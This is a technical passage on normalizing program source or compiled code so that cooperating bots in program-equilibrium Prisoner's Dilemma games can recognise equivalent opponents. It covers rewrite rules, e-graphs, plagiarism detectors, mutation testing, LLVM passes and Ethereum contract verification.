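A game should specify one version of Python, because the format of the tree can change with each release. Since version 3.13, `ast.dump` has left out empty lists by default, so a program's normal form may have a different hash than it did in version 3.12. According to the Python documentation, a sufficiently large or complex text can also crash the parser. A normalizer always has to halt, so the game should limit the length and nesting of programs.

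### Rewrite rules for the cooperator

#### Expanding shorthand

Python has a separate type of node for `a += 4`, so its tree differs from that of `a = a + 4`. Rivers and Koedinger (2015), in *Data-Driven Hint Generation in Vast Solution Spaces*, describe a Python tutoring system that expands the first form into the second. This is safe if `a` is a number or a string, but not if it is a list:

```python
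def play(me, opp):
    a = []
    b = a
    a += ["x"]
    return "CD"[len(b)]
```

Here `a` and `b` are two names for one list, and `+=` changes that list. The length of `b` becomes 1, so the program defects. The expanded form creates a new list for `a` and leaves `b` empty, so the program cooperates.

Rivers and Koedinger's system also splits `1 < a < 4` into `1 < a and a < 4`. If the middle term is a function call, the split version can call the function twice, so the rewrite is safe only if the function has no side effects.

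The system checks conditions like these by working out the types of variables. A teacher specifies the types of a function's parameters, and the system follows them through the program as far as it can. In a program game, `me` and `opp` are always strings, so the normalizer has their types from the start.

#### Choosing one order for the branches

This version of the cooperator tests for a mismatch and has no `else`:

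```python
def play(me, opp):
    if opp != me:
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Two rules give it the usual shape. When the `if` branch always returns, N can move the statements that follow the `if` into an `else`. It can then replace `!=` with `==` and swap the branches. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) uses the second rule to detect plagiarism in Java programs, along with a similar one for conditions that begin with "not". It mentions the missing `else` as one of countless variants that its rules don't cover.

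The second rule requires `!=` to be the opposite of `==`. This is true for strings, but a Python class can define the two operators independently.

Order comparisons need more care. Rivers and Koedinger's system turns `not (a < b)` into `a >= b`, which is wrong if either value is NaN (the floating-point value for "not a number"), because every order comparison with NaN is false. For example, if x is NaN, `"DC"[not (x < 0)]` gives C but `"DC"[x >= 0]` gives D. In an `if` statement, N can avoid the problem by keeping the comparison, removing `not` and swapping the branches.

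#### Sorting operands

Equality of strings is symmetric, so N can put the two sides of `opp == me` in a fixed order. If it numbers the parameters by position and sorts by number, the test always becomes `%1 == %2`. This also handles the program that declares `def play(opp, me)`, which renaming alone gave a different normal form.

Other operators are riskier:

- **Addition.** `"C" + "D"` and `"D" + "C"` are different strings. For floating-point numbers, swapping two operands is safe, but reordering three may not be. `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 == 0.6` is false in Python, while `0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 == 0.6` is true, because the rounding errors differ.
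- **And, or.** Python's `or` returns its first operand that counts as true, so `return "C" or "D"` cooperates and `return "D" or "C"` defects. The left operand can also protect the right one. In `opp and opp[0] == "d"`, Python reads the first character only if the text isn't empty, and the reversed version crashes on an empty text.
- **Function calls.** Sorting can change which call runs first. The order doesn't matter in `N(opp) == N(me)`, because N always halts and has no side effects, but it can matter if both calls draw from the same random number generator.

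#### Inlining temporary variables

If a program stores `opp == me` in a variable called `same` and uses it once, N can replace the variable with the comparison. Maisch and colleagues allow this only if the program refers to the variable exactly once after declaring it, that reference only reads the variable, and the stored expression still has the same value at that point.

The last condition matters in this cooperator:

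```python
def play(me, opp):
    opp = N(opp)
    me = N(me)
    same = opp == me
    if same:
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

An opponent can copy the cooperator and move `same = opp == me` to the top of the function. The copy then compares the original texts, which differ, so it defects. If N inlines `same` without checking whether `opp` and `me` have changed since it was assigned, the two programs have the same normal form, so the cooperator plays C and gets 0.

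Inlining can also move a calculation into a loop, where it runs on every pass instead of once. The result may be the same, but Howard requires each program to answer within a fixed time or number of steps, so a slower version could exceed the limit.

#### Deleting code that has no effect

A program may contain an assignment that it never uses. Deleting `count = 0` is harmless, but consider this line at the start of a normalizing cooperator:

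```python
    waste = 9 ** 9 ** 9
```

The result has about 370 million digits, and calculating it would exceed any reasonable time limit. If the game counts late programs as defecting, a program containing this line defects against everyone. A normalizer that deletes the line because nothing uses `waste` gives that program the same normal form as the cooperator. The line `waste = 1 / 0` causes the same problem if the game counts a crash as defection. N should therefore delete an unused assignment only if its right-hand side can't crash, run for long or have side effects.

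When a program has a strict deadline, even `count = 0` isn't entirely harmless, because enough copies would make the program late. Limiting program length prevents this if N never deletes statements from inside loops.

Code after a `return` never runs, but in Python it can still affect the function. Even an unreachable `N = 0` makes `N` local to the function. An unreachable `yield` turns `play` into a generator, a function that produces a sequence of values, so calling it no longer returns a move. Before deleting unreachable code, N has to check that it contains no `yield` and doesn't make local any name that the rest of the function uses.

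#### Ordering independent statements

Two neighboring statements can change places if neither writes a variable that the other reads or writes. For example, `a = N(me)` and `b = N(opp)` meet this condition. The statements also must not return, crash, print or use a shared source of random numbers.

To sort statements before numbering their local variables, N can replace the variables' names with a blank, which puts `_ = N(%1)` before `_ = N(%2)`. If this makes two statements identical, as with `a = []` and `b = []`, N also has to compare how the program uses each variable, or it may miss a match.

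#### Applying the rules together

Suppose another author writes the normalizing cooperator like this:

```python
def play(mine, theirs):
    count = 0
    a = N(theirs)
    b = N(mine)
    if not (a == b):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

1. Deleting unused code removes `count = 0`.
2. Inlining `a` and `b` changes the condition to `not (N(theirs) == N(mine))`.
3. The final `return "C"` moves into an `else`.
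4. Removing `not` swaps the two branches.
5. Numbering the parameters and sorting the operands gives `N(%1) == N(%2)`.

The result is identical to the normal form of the original five-line program. The one-line version that returns `"DC"[N(opp) == N(me)]` still doesn't match, because none of these rules converts indexing into an `if` statement.

### Termination and confluence

A set of rules terminates if no program can be rewritten forever. A rule that turns every `x == y` into `y == x` never terminates, because it applies again to its own result. Swapping the two sides only when they are out of order fixes this. Two rules can also prevent termination by undoing each other. Rivers and Koedinger's system turns `(a and b) or (a and c)` into `a and (b or c)`, and if it also had the reverse rule, it could alternate between the two forms forever.

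A designer can prove that the rewriting terminates by finding a quantity that every rule reduces and that can't fall forever, such as the number of nodes in the tree.

Rules that terminate can still give different results when applied in different orders. If the order never affects the final result, the rules are confluent. These two rules for whole numbers are not:

1. `x * 2` becomes `x << 1`, which shifts the binary digits of x one place to the left.
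2. `(x * 2) // 2` becomes `x`.

Applying rule 2 to `(a * 2) // 2` gives `a`. Applying rule 1 instead gives `(a << 1) // 2`, which neither rule can simplify. *egg* (Willsey, Nandi and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to explain why the order of optimizations is a problem for compilers.

A normalizer could always try rule 2 first, which would give each text a single normal form. The normalizer would still be sound, because both rules preserve behavior. But if Row writes `(a * 2) // 2` and Column writes `(a << 1) // 2`, their programs still wouldn't match.

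Maisch and colleagues apply each rule until it has no more matches, then move on to the next. A later rule can therefore create a new match for an earlier rule. A designer can make N idempotent by repeating the whole list until no rule changes anything.

#### Completion

The results `a` and `(a << 1) // 2` form a critical pair, which arises when two rules apply to overlapping parts of the same expression. Newman's lemma (1942) makes it possible to test for confluence by checking such pairs. If the rules terminate and both sides of every critical pair can reach the same result, the rules are confluent.

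The Knuth–Bendix completion procedure tries to repair rules that fail this test. It simplifies both sides of each critical pair as far as possible, and if they still differ, it adds a rule from one to the other. Here it adds:

3. `(x << 1) // 2` becomes `x`.

Both orders now give `a`, and Row's and Column's programs match. But completion doesn't always succeed. It can keep adding rules forever, or reach an equation such as `x + y = y + x`, which would loop if used as a rule in either direction.

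Even a successful completion doesn't make N complete in the sense used for program games. N then gives the same normal form to all programs that can be proved equivalent from the rules, but two programs can behave alike for reasons the rules don't cover.

#### Equality graphs

An equality graph, or e-graph, avoids choosing an order for the rules by keeping the old expression whenever a rule produces a new one. It groups equivalent expressions into classes, and each operator points to classes instead of individual expressions. Once `a * 2` and `a << 1` are in the same class, `(a * 2) // 2` and `(a << 1) // 2` are also in the same class.

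Researchers developed e-graphs for theorem provers in the late 1970s. The egg library, by Willsey and colleagues, uses them for equality saturation, which applies all the rules until they add nothing new. A rule that swaps operands doesn't cause an endless loop, because applying it again only produces expressions already in the graph. A designer can also include both a rule and its reverse. If a rule turns `x << 1` back into `x * 2`, the graph for Column's expression will also contain `a`.

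The normalizer then extracts the expression in the final class that scores lowest on a chosen measure, such as length, and breaks ties alphabetically. To compare only two programs, it could instead put both in one graph and check whether they end up in the same class. Willsey and colleagues tested this method on equations used to optimize deep-learning models. Their library verified them in 1.56 seconds, while the general-purpose solver Z3 took 24.65 seconds.

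Saturation may never happen. *rEGGression* (2025), which uses e-graphs to explore mathematical models fitted to data, warns that some rules make the graph grow without limit. A normalizer therefore needs a limit, preferably a fixed number of steps, because a time limit would make the normal form depend on the computer's speed.

If the rules are sound, stopping early can miss matches but can't create false ones. However, comparing pairs directly may then fail to be transitive, as with the similarity thresholds discussed earlier. Extracting a normal form from each program separately avoids this problem.

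### Standard forms for student programs

Rivers and Koedinger's tutoring system, ITAP, gives hints to students learning Python. Students solve the same exercise in many ways, so ITAP rewrites each attempt to a standard form before looking for the nearest correct solution. Besides applying the rules already described, it evaluates constant expressions, moves the code of small helper functions into the main function, and replaces an `if` that only returns `True` or `False` with its condition.

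In the test data, 15 students working on 15 short exercises produced 585 program states, one each time they compiled changed code. Of these states, 21% had syntax errors. Standardizing whitespace and comments reduced the number of distinct states by 19.3%. With the rewrite rules, the reduction was 39.6%. The reduction was 60% for correct programs and 26% for programs that ran but gave wrong answers, since students make mistakes in more ways than they write correct solutions.

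The results varied widely between exercises. For correct solutions, the reduction was 93% in an exercise called `isNegative` but only 10% in `onlyTwoTrue`, where solutions often contained complicated Boolean expressions.

Rivers and Koedinger then turned off one rule at a time. The table gives the share of the total reduction that disappeared without each rule.

| Rule turned off | Loss for correct programs | Loss for incorrect programs |
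|---|---|---|
| Collapsing `if` statements | 44% | 26% |
| Deleting unused code | 27% | 51% |
| Sorting operands | 27% | 16% |
| Inlining variables | 24% | 7% |
| Removing unnecessary type conversions | 22% | 19% |
| Calculating constants | 9% | 12% |

The losses for correct programs add up to more than 100% because two programs may need several rules to match, and turning off any one of those rules prevents the match. Six other rules made no difference in these exercises.

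These percentages don't give the chance that two independent authors' programs match. Many states are successive attempts by the same student, and the exercises were very short.

Side conditions also caused trouble. ITAP collapses an `if` only when it can establish that the condition is Boolean. In one case, a suggested edit added `or` and a placeholder string to the condition, so the rule no longer applied and the program got a different normal form and target solution. Such effects led to loops of hints that undid each other in fewer than 1% of states. Two authors' programs can likewise fail to match if N can infer a variable's type in only one of them.

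### Normalization in the plagiarism detector JPlag

JPlag compares students' programs as sequences of tokens such as "loop start" and "assignment", leaving out names and values. A program called Mossad defeats this comparison by inserting statements into a copied program until its similarity to the original falls below a chosen level. *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization* (Sağlam, Brödel and colleagues, 2024) adds a step that reverses such changes.

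The step builds a graph with one node per statement. It marks a statement as critical if it affects the program's behavior other than through variables, for example by printing, and it records which variables each statement reads and writes. Then it does two things:

1. It deletes every statement whose results never reach a critical statement, directly or through other variables.
2. It sorts the remaining statements by their distance from the start of the graph, respecting their dependencies, and breaks ties by token type.

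In one example, a program prints the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10. The disguised copy contains an unused variable called `debug` and increases its counter before printing instead of after. The first step deletes `debug`, the second restores the order, and the two token sequences become identical.

Sağlam and colleagues tested the method on 1,115 Java programs and 285 disguised copies, from four student assignments. The table shows the average similarity between copies and their originals.

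| Disguise | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted statements | Under 25% | Over 96% |
| Reordered statements | 90% or more | Over 98% |
| Both | Under 20% | Over 95% |

The similarity of unrelated programs rose by less than 1% on average. For the assignment with the most programs (626), normalization added 0.89 seconds to about 200,000 comparisons.

These scores are high enough to alert a teacher, but a normalizing cooperator cooperates only on an exact match. JPlag's tokens are also too coarse for a program game, because they don't distinguish `return "C"` from `return "D"`. A normalizer could use the dependency graph but would have to keep the names and values.

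The same research group later developed Nocte, for which Maisch and colleagues wrote their 14 rewrite rules. It handles disguises that restructure code, such as by adding variables or swapping branches. On programs disguised this way, the median similarity of copies exceeded that of unrelated programs by 76 to 92 percentage points. On copies rewritten by the language model GPT-4, Nocte's improvement over JPlag was negligible. The rules did not cover GPT-4's changes to loops and whole algorithms, or its replacement of code with calls to library functions.

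Plagiarists try to make equivalent programs look different, whereas an exploiter in a program game tries to make different programs look equivalent. Tests on disguised copies therefore provide little evidence of safety, and two of Nocte's rules would be dangerous for a cooperator:

- **Converting `for` to `while`.** Nocte moves the step that advances the counter to the end of the loop's body. In the original `for` loop, `continue` skips to that step, but in the `while` loop it skips over it. A program that finishes can therefore get the same normal form as one that loops forever.
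- **Deleting methods that only throw an exception.** Nocte also deletes empty methods. Suppose a cooperator calls an empty method named `check`, and an opponent submits a copy in which `check` throws an exception. Without the two definitions, the programs look the same, but the copy crashes and may count as defecting.

### Comparing only part of a program

#### Howard's subroutine

Howard's proposal to compare only the subroutine used for the Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to implement with syntax trees. Suppose the game's language includes a function called `part`, which finds the function named `decide` in a program:

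```python
def part(text):
    for node in ast.parse(text).body:
        if isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef) and node.name == "decide":
            return ast.dump(node)
```

The cooperator then consists of two functions:

```python
def decide(me, opp):
    if part(opp) == part(me):
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"

def play(me, opp):
    return decide(me, opp)
```

An opponent can copy `decide` exactly and defect by changing something else:

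| Change outside the copied function | Why the opponent defects |
|---|---|
| `play` calls `decide`, ignores the result and returns `"D"` | The copied function doesn't determine the move |
| A second `decide` below the first always returns `"D"` | `part` finds the first definition, but Python uses the last |
| The program defines its own `part`, which returns the whole text | The copied function now compares whole programs, which differ |
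| The first line of the program is `1 / 0` | The program crashes before it can choose a move |

In all four cases, the cooperator finds a matching subroutine and plays C. Howard's version would check which subroutine the opponent actually uses to play the game, but no algorithm can determine this for every program. A cooperator could instead require `play` to consist only of `return decide(me, opp)`, which prevents the first attack but not the others.

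The simplest solution is for the referee to extract `decide` from each program and run it alone, so that the rest of the program has no effect. If `decide` is allowed to call other functions, the comparison has to include all of them and any code that runs before `decide`.

Howard also describes two programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but not with their own copies. Comparing normal forms can't reproduce this, since every program has the same normal form as its copy.

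#### Templates with free slots

A template fixes most of a program and leaves slots for each author to fill. If N replaces the contents of every slot with the same marker, all programs that follow the template have the same normal form.

Most slots are unsafe. An opponent can put `return "D"` in a slot at the start of `play`, or fill the slot in `if N(opp) == N(me) and SLOT` with `False`. But a slot can be safe even if its contents affect the program's moves:

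```python
def outside(me, opp):
    SLOT

def play(me, opp):
    if N(opp) == N(me):
        return "C"
    else:
        return outside(me, opp)
```

The code in this slot runs only against programs that don't follow the template, so any two programs that follow it cooperate whatever their slots contain. N is unsound here because it gives the same normal form to programs that behave differently against opponents that don't follow the template. Even so, two programs whose slots contain `return "D"` form an equilibrium. A player who changes only the contents of the slot still gets 3, and one who stops following the template gets at most 1.

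Authors can therefore agree on how their programs treat each other and still choose different policies for outsiders. One program could defect against all outsiders, while another could search for a proof that an outsider will cooperate, as Barasz and colleagues' programs do.

The slot has to be the body of a separate function. If authors could write their own expression after `return` in the last line of `play`, an opponent could use `(N := "D")`, which assigns to `N` within an expression. That assignment would make `N` local to `play`, so the program would crash at the comparison.

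A separate function still leaves one loophole because, according to the Python documentation, code can parse and still fail to compile. For example, a slot that contains only `break`, which is allowed only inside a loop, parses and gives the program the same normal form as the cooperators. The program then fails to compile, and if a program without a move counts as defecting, its author gets 5. N should therefore give the template's normal form only to programs that both parse and compile.

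## Comparing compiled intermediate code

Compilers contain hundreds of rewrite rules that preserve a program's behavior. A compiler translates source code into an intermediate representation, a simple language between source text and machine code, and then applies these rules to make the program run faster. A normalizer can reuse the rules by compiling both programs and comparing the optimized intermediate code.

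The examples below are in C, because C compilers do most of their optimizing before the program runs. We assume the game supplies a function `same(a, b)`, which always halts, has no side effects, and returns 1 if two texts are identical and 0 otherwise.

### Jumps and single assignments

Here are two exact-match cooperators with different control flow. The first is the usual one:

```c
char play(const char *me, const char *opp) {
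    if (same(opp, me))
        return 'C';
    else
        return 'D';
}
```

The second is clumsier:

```c
char play(const char *me, const char *opp) {
    char move = 'D';
    int checks = 2 - 1;
    if (checks > 0) {
        if (same(opp, me))
            move = 'C';
        if (!same(opp, me))
            move = 'D';
    }
    return move;
}
```

A compiler splits each function into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions always executed from top to bottom. Every `if`, `for`, `while` and `goto` becomes a jump from the end of one block to the start of another, so the intermediate code usually doesn't show whether the programmer wrote a `for` loop or a `while` loop. Compiling also avoids the mistake in Nocte's conversion of `for` loops, because `continue` becomes an explicit jump to the block that advances the counter.

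The compiler then converts the code to static single-assignment form (SSA), in which each variable gets its value in exactly one place. The second program assigns to `move` three times, so each assignment gets its own variable. Where two paths meet, an instruction called phi selects a value according to the block the program came from. In simplified notation, the second program becomes:

```text
start:   move1 = 'D'
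         checks1 = 2 - 1
         if checks1 > 0 go to first, else go to end
first:   t1 = same(opp, me)
         if t1 go to yes, else go to second
yes:     move2 = 'C'
         go to second
second:  move3 = phi(move1 from first, move2 from yes)
         t2 = same(opp, me)
         if t2 go to end, else go to no
no:      move4 = 'D'
         go to end
end:     move5 = phi(move1 from start, move3 from second, move4 from no)
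         return move5
```

Single assignment makes some attacks on tree normalizers harmless. In one opponent from the previous section, `same = opp == me` was moved above the lines that normalize the two texts, and a careless inlining rule hid the difference. In SSA, the original program compares `opp2` with `me2`, while the opponent's copy compares `opp1` with `me1`, so inlining keeps the comparisons distinct without a check for whether a variable has changed.

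### Two cooperators that become identical

An optimizer consists of passes, each of which makes one kind of change to the whole program. The pass names below come from LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, a widely used compiler for C and C++.

1. **Constant propagation** (`sccp`) replaces `checks1` with 1. Since 1 is always greater than 0, the jump from `start` to `end` disappears.
2. **Value numbering** (`gvn`) finds that `t1` and `t2` call the same function with the same inputs, and replaces `t2` with `t1`. This is safe only because `same` has no side effects.
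3. **Jump threading** (`jump-threading`) uses the result of the first test to skip the second. A program that has passed through `yes` must go on to `end`, and one that hasn't must go to `no`.
4. **Dead code elimination** (`adce`) deletes `checks1` and everything else that no longer affects the result, and `simplifycfg` merges the leftover blocks.

What remains is one call and one choice:

```text
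start:  t1 = same(opp, me)
        if t1 go to yes, else go to no
yes:    go to end
no:     go to end
end:    move = phi('C' from yes, 'D' from no)
        return move
```

The first program has two `return` statements. Another pass, `mergereturn`, gives every function a single exit, which turns those statements into the same phi instruction. The two programs are now identical except for the names of variables and blocks.

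The order of the passes matters here, as it does for rewrite rules on trees. Jump threading could skip the second test only because value numbering had first shown that both tests use the same value.

### A pair that stays different

This cooperator compares the texts one character at a time. In C, the character `'\0'` marks the end of a text.

```c
char play(const char *me, const char *opp) {
    int i = 0;
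    while (opp[i] == me[i]) {
        if (opp[i] == '\0')
            return 'C';
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return 'D';
}
```

This program makes the same moves as the other two, but its compiled form contains a loop where theirs contain a call to `same`. None of the passes above turns the loop into the call or the call into the loop.

Compilers standardize some loops. LLVM's `indvars` pass turns `for (i = 7; i*i < 1000; ++i)` into `for (i = 0; i != 25; ++i)`, because the original loop runs 25 times, with `i` going from 7 to 31. That loop's number of iterations is known in advance, whereas the cooperator's loop runs until the texts differ or end.

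The compiler could also inline `same`, copying its body into the first two programs. The programs would then match only if `same` had been written with the same loop. It might instead compare the lengths first, or work backward from the last character. A compiler developer could add a rule for any one of these loops, but there would always be another way to write the comparison.

### Trivial Compiler Equivalence

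Software testing researchers have measured how often compilation makes equivalent programs identical. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `>` replaced with `>=`. Good tests should detect the changes. But some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them, and testers waste time trying.

People are unreliable at spotting these equivalent mutants. In a 1980 study by Acree, testers judged about 80% of cases correctly. In 8% of cases, they called a mutant equivalent when it wasn't, an error that a defector could exploit.

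Baldwin and Sayward suggested in 1979 that compiler optimizations could find equivalent mutants. Offutt and Craft built six such optimizations into a testing tool for Fortran in 1994 and found 45% of the equivalent mutants on average. In *Trivial Compiler Equivalence* (2015), Papadakis, Jia and colleagues proposed a method that needs no special tool. They compile the original and the mutant with an ordinary compiler and check whether the two output files are identical.

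In *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations* (2017), Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues extended the study from C to Java. To measure what share of equivalent mutants the method catches, they used 990 mutants from 18 C programs and 196 from 6 Java programs, all of which people had already identified as equivalent by hand.

| Language | Tool and setting | Equivalent mutants found | Share |
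|---|---|---|---|
| C | gcc, no optimization | 101 of 990 | 10% |
| C | gcc, `-O` | 285 of 990 | 29% |
| C | gcc, `-O2` | 301 of 990 | 30% |
| C | gcc, `-O3` | 300 of 990 | 30% |
| Java | javac | 0 of 196 | 0% |
| Java | Soot | 105 of 196 | 54% |

The standard Java compiler, javac, found nothing because Java leaves most optimization until the program runs. Soot is a separate tool that optimizes compiled Java code.

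Java's higher share probably reflects the kinds of mutants in the test more than the quality of the optimizer, since Kintis and colleagues consider gcc's optimizations far more advanced than Soot's. They also tested larger Java programs, where 3,770 of the 3,904 equivalent mutants that Soot found came from inserting `++` or `--` next to a variable. Changing `return x` to `return x++`, for example, has no effect because the program reads `x` before increasing it and never uses it again, and an optimizer can easily remove the unused result.

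The results also varied widely between programs and types of change. With `-O3`, gcc found every equivalent mutant in a small C program called Min but only 9% in one called Tcas. Soot found between 0% and 94%, depending on the program. In C, the method found 45% of the mutants that alter a value which never reaches the output, but only 6% of those in code that never runs. Proving that code never runs can require facts about the program's inputs that a compiler doesn't have.

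These figures may overstate how well compilation would work in a program game, because each mutant has only one edit, while two independently written programs may differ in many places, and a single remaining difference prevents a match. They may also understate it, because many mutants are equivalent for reasons that have little to do with programming style. Replacing `x` with `abs(x)` is harmless only if `x` is never negative, which may be hard for a compiler to establish. Stylistic changes, such as reversing the branches of an `if` statement or adding a temporary variable, don't depend on such facts.

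The method is fast enough for a tournament. Kintis and colleagues applied it to 129,161 mutants of parts of six C programs, including Git and the text editor Vim. Compiling them all with `-O3` took about 374,000 seconds of processor time, or under 3 seconds per mutant, and the comparisons added about 3,000 seconds. With the results from all four gcc settings combined, 7.4% of the mutants were identical to the original after compilation, and another 21% duplicated other mutants.

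### LLVM's normalizing pass

Optimized programs can still differ in the names of their variables and the order of their instructions. In November 2024, contributors to LLVM added a pass called `normalize` that standardizes both. It helps compiler developers compare two differently optimized versions of a program without looking through differences that don't matter.

The source code, LLVM's *IRNormalizer.cpp*, shows what it does to each function:

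1. It numbers the parameters `a0`, `a1` and so on.
2. It names each block after a hash of the operations in it that return a value or have side effects.
3. It moves each instruction that only calculates a value to just before the first instruction in the block that uses it.
4. It names each instruction after its operation and its inputs.
5. It sorts the inputs of operations such as addition, where the order doesn't matter.

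A normalizer should use the option that renames everything, since the pass can otherwise keep names that the code already has.

The third step keeps all instructions that read or write memory in their original order. This is safe but misses some matches, such as the earlier pair of programs that compute `N(me)` and `N(opp)` in different orders. Both calls read text from memory, so the pass doesn't swap them.

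The pass doesn't yet reorder blocks, so two programs with the same blocks and jumps can still have their blocks in a different order. A comment in the source code lists reordering as work still to do.

A program's normal form also has to be the same on every computer and every run. LLVM's general-purpose hash function doesn't guarantee this, so the pass includes its own hash function. Sh0g0-1758, in *[mlir] Add Normalize pass*, describes the problem in a similar pass for MLIR, a related framework, where the standard hash gave variables different names each time the pass ran. A cooperator using such a pass could defect against its own copy.

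LLVM's developers removed earlier versions of the `normalize` pass after automated builds failed, and the contributors who revived it had to rewrite its reordering step because that step could separate values from the instructions that used them. An opponent could search for a similar bug that gives a defector the same normal form as a cooperator.

### Merging identical functions

Another LLVM pass, `mergefunc`, finds functions that do the same thing so that the compiler can keep only one copy. It compares functions directly, without creating a normal form. LLVM's *MergeFunctions pass, how it works* explains that the pass starts at the first block of each function and follows the jumps, so it ignores the order of the blocks in the file and any blocks that no jump reaches.

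During this walk, the pass ignores the original names and gives each value a number in order of first appearance, like the renaming method described earlier. A normalizer could fill the gap in `normalize` by printing the blocks in the order of this walk.

`mergefunc` also puts differing functions in a fixed order, so it can store them in a sorted tree and look up a new one without comparing it with all the others. In a tournament of 1,000 programs, a balanced tree would need about 10 comparisons per program instead of up to 999. LLVM's developers also tried hashing, but the tree was up to 15% faster in their tests. A comparison can stop at the first difference, whereas hashing has to read both functions in full.

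Two copies of a recursive factorial function may differ only in that `fact0` calls `fact0` and `fact1` calls `fact1`. An early version of the pass matched such functions, but its comparison wasn't transitive, so it couldn't sort functions consistently. The developers gave up these matches, which affected four or five functions in 10,000.

### Results that change with the compiler

People who write optimizers choose standard forms that make later optimizations easier. nikic's article *LLVM* (2023) gives the example of two equivalent expressions, `(x + 2) * 3` and `x * 3 + 6`. LLVM rewrites the first as the second because it can always multiply out the parentheses, whereas some expanded expressions, such as `x * 3 + 5`, can't be factored this way in whole numbers. The expanded form also lets LLVM combine constants when a program adds 5 to the result, giving `x * 3 + 11`.

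A normalizer benefits from these choices but can't rely on them. According to nikic, no document defines LLVM's standard form, which amounts to "whatever InstCombine produces", where InstCombine is the pass that simplifies expressions. Some of its choices are arbitrary, and developers change them when another form works better. Two players who use different versions of LLVM may therefore get different normal forms from the same source code.

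The intermediate code also depends on the target platform. When compiling for Linux, LLVM can replace a call to `strrchr`, which finds the last occurrence of a character, with a call to `memrchr`. It doesn't do this for Windows, where the standard library has no `memrchr`. Pointer sizes and memory layouts also differ between targets.

Later stages of compilation add more variation because they optimize for speed on a particular processor. LLVM standardizes `x + x` to `x << 1`, for instance, and then turns it back into an addition for x86 processors. A normalizer should therefore compare the code after the standardizing passes and before these later stages, instead of finished machine code as Papadakis and colleagues did.

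Stronger optimization doesn't always produce more matches. In the large C programs, Kintis and colleagues counted all the equivalent mutants that at least one gcc setting had found, then checked how many of them each setting found alone:

| Program | No optimization | `-O` | `-O2` | `-O3` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vim, expression evaluator | 49% | 88% | 61% | 63% |
| Vim, spelling checker | 33% | 76% | 93% | 87% |
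| All programs | 49% | 86% | 83% | 84% |

A rule that cooperates if the programs match under any setting isn't transitive, and a similarity threshold has the same problem. For example, p and q may match only under `-O`, and q and r only under `-O2`. The rules of the game therefore have to specify one setting. They also have to specify the compiler version and the target, or let a referee do all the compiling.

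### Undefined behavior

C leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest number that an `int` can hold. A compiler may then optimize the program as if the operation never happens. Consider this function:

```c
int wraps(int n) {
    return n + 1 < n;
}
```

Without optimization, `wraps(2147483647)` returns 1 on most computers, because adding 1 to the largest `int` gives the smallest one. An optimizing compiler can replace the whole body with `return 0`, because n + 1 is less than n only if the addition overflows.

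An opponent could copy the cooperator and add a line that returns `'D'` if `wraps(2147483647)` is true. The compiler is allowed to delete that line, and the copy then has the same normal form as the cooperator. If the game runs the original source without optimization, the copy defects and the cooperator gets 0. The C standard permits both results, so this is not a compiler bug.

Other kinds of undefined behavior can lead the compiler to remove larger pieces of code. According to LLVM's documentation, InstCombine often turns instructions with undefined behavior into unreachable code, which later passes can delete.

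Even `x + x` and `x << 1` aren't interchangeable in LLVM. If a program never gives x a value, each use of x can produce a different number, so `x + x` could be odd. The shift uses x only once, so its result is always even. An optimizer may replace code only with code whose every possible result was also possible in the original. LLVM can therefore replace the addition with the shift, but it can't do the reverse without an extra instruction.

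A referee that runs the compiled normal forms prevents these attacks. The game could instead use a language without undefined behavior. In Python, whole numbers can grow until the computer runs out of memory, so n + 1 is always greater than n.

### Contract verification on Ethereum

Users of Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts, already rely on comparisons of compiled code. Ethereum stores each contract as bytecode, a compiled form that is hard for people to read. To show what a contract does, its author can publish the source code. A verification service then compiles that source and checks whether the result matches the stored bytecode.

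The compiler for Solidity, Ethereum's main contract language, normally adds the hash of a metadata file to the end of the bytecode. The file contains the compiler settings and a hash of each source file. According to Sourcify, a verification service, changing a comment or a variable name changes the hash at the end but not the rest of the bytecode.

| Change to the source | Instructions | Metadata hash | Result |
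|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | Same | Exact match |
| Different comment or variable name | Same | Different | Match |
| Different behavior | Different | Different | No match |

An exact match is valuable to people who read the source, because without it someone could publish a version with misleading comments or variable names that still compiles to the right instructions. Sourcify therefore argues that only bytecode with the metadata hash allows foolproof verification. Other services leave the hash out of the comparison because, as Sourcify points out, even a change in whitespace alters it.

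A cooperator should ignore comments. An Ethereum contract can look up a hash of another contract's bytecode, but the hash also covers the metadata, so a cooperator that compared hashes would defect over one edited comment. It would have to read the other contract's bytecode and remove the metadata before comparing. This is safe as long as the cooperator never reads its own metadata or jumps into it, because a contract with the same instructions can't do so either.

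Verifying a contract is easier than matching two independent programs. The service compares the bytecode with the source code that supposedly produced it, and can use the same compiler version and settings as the author. Even so, Sourcify reports that the same source code can compile differently on different platforms, and considers this a bigger problem than changes in comments or whitespace.

### Programs in different languages

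*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* claims that an agent written in C++ and another written in Python will defect against each other. This is true of programs that compare source texts. A shared intermediate representation could remove part of the difference between languages. Clang, for example, compiles C, C++ and Objective-C to LLVM's intermediate code, so a normalizer can compare the compiled forms of programs written in any of these languages.

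If Row writes the first cooperator in C and Column writes the same lines in C++, their compiled functions will have different names. C++ allows several functions with the same name, so on Linux the compiler adds the parameter types to the name and turns `play` into `_Z4playPKcS0_`. The normalizer can fix this by giving the entry function a standard name. The rest of the code should then match if both programs call the built-in `same` function.

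The compiled programs may not match if each programmer uses the usual method in their own language. A C programmer would probably call `strcmp`, which reads two texts until they differ or end. A C++ programmer would probably store the texts as `std::string` objects and compare them with `==`, which typically checks their lengths first. Compilation puts both methods in the same notation but leaves them as different as the direct comparison and the character-by-character loop.

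Python is harder to compare with C++ this way because its standard implementation compiles source code to its own bytecode, which an interpreter then runs. A compiler from Python to LLVM would still have to represent Python's whole numbers of unlimited size and its text objects, which store their lengths. A simple comparison would typically become a call to a Python support library, while the C++ version would use a different library or compare the bytes directly.

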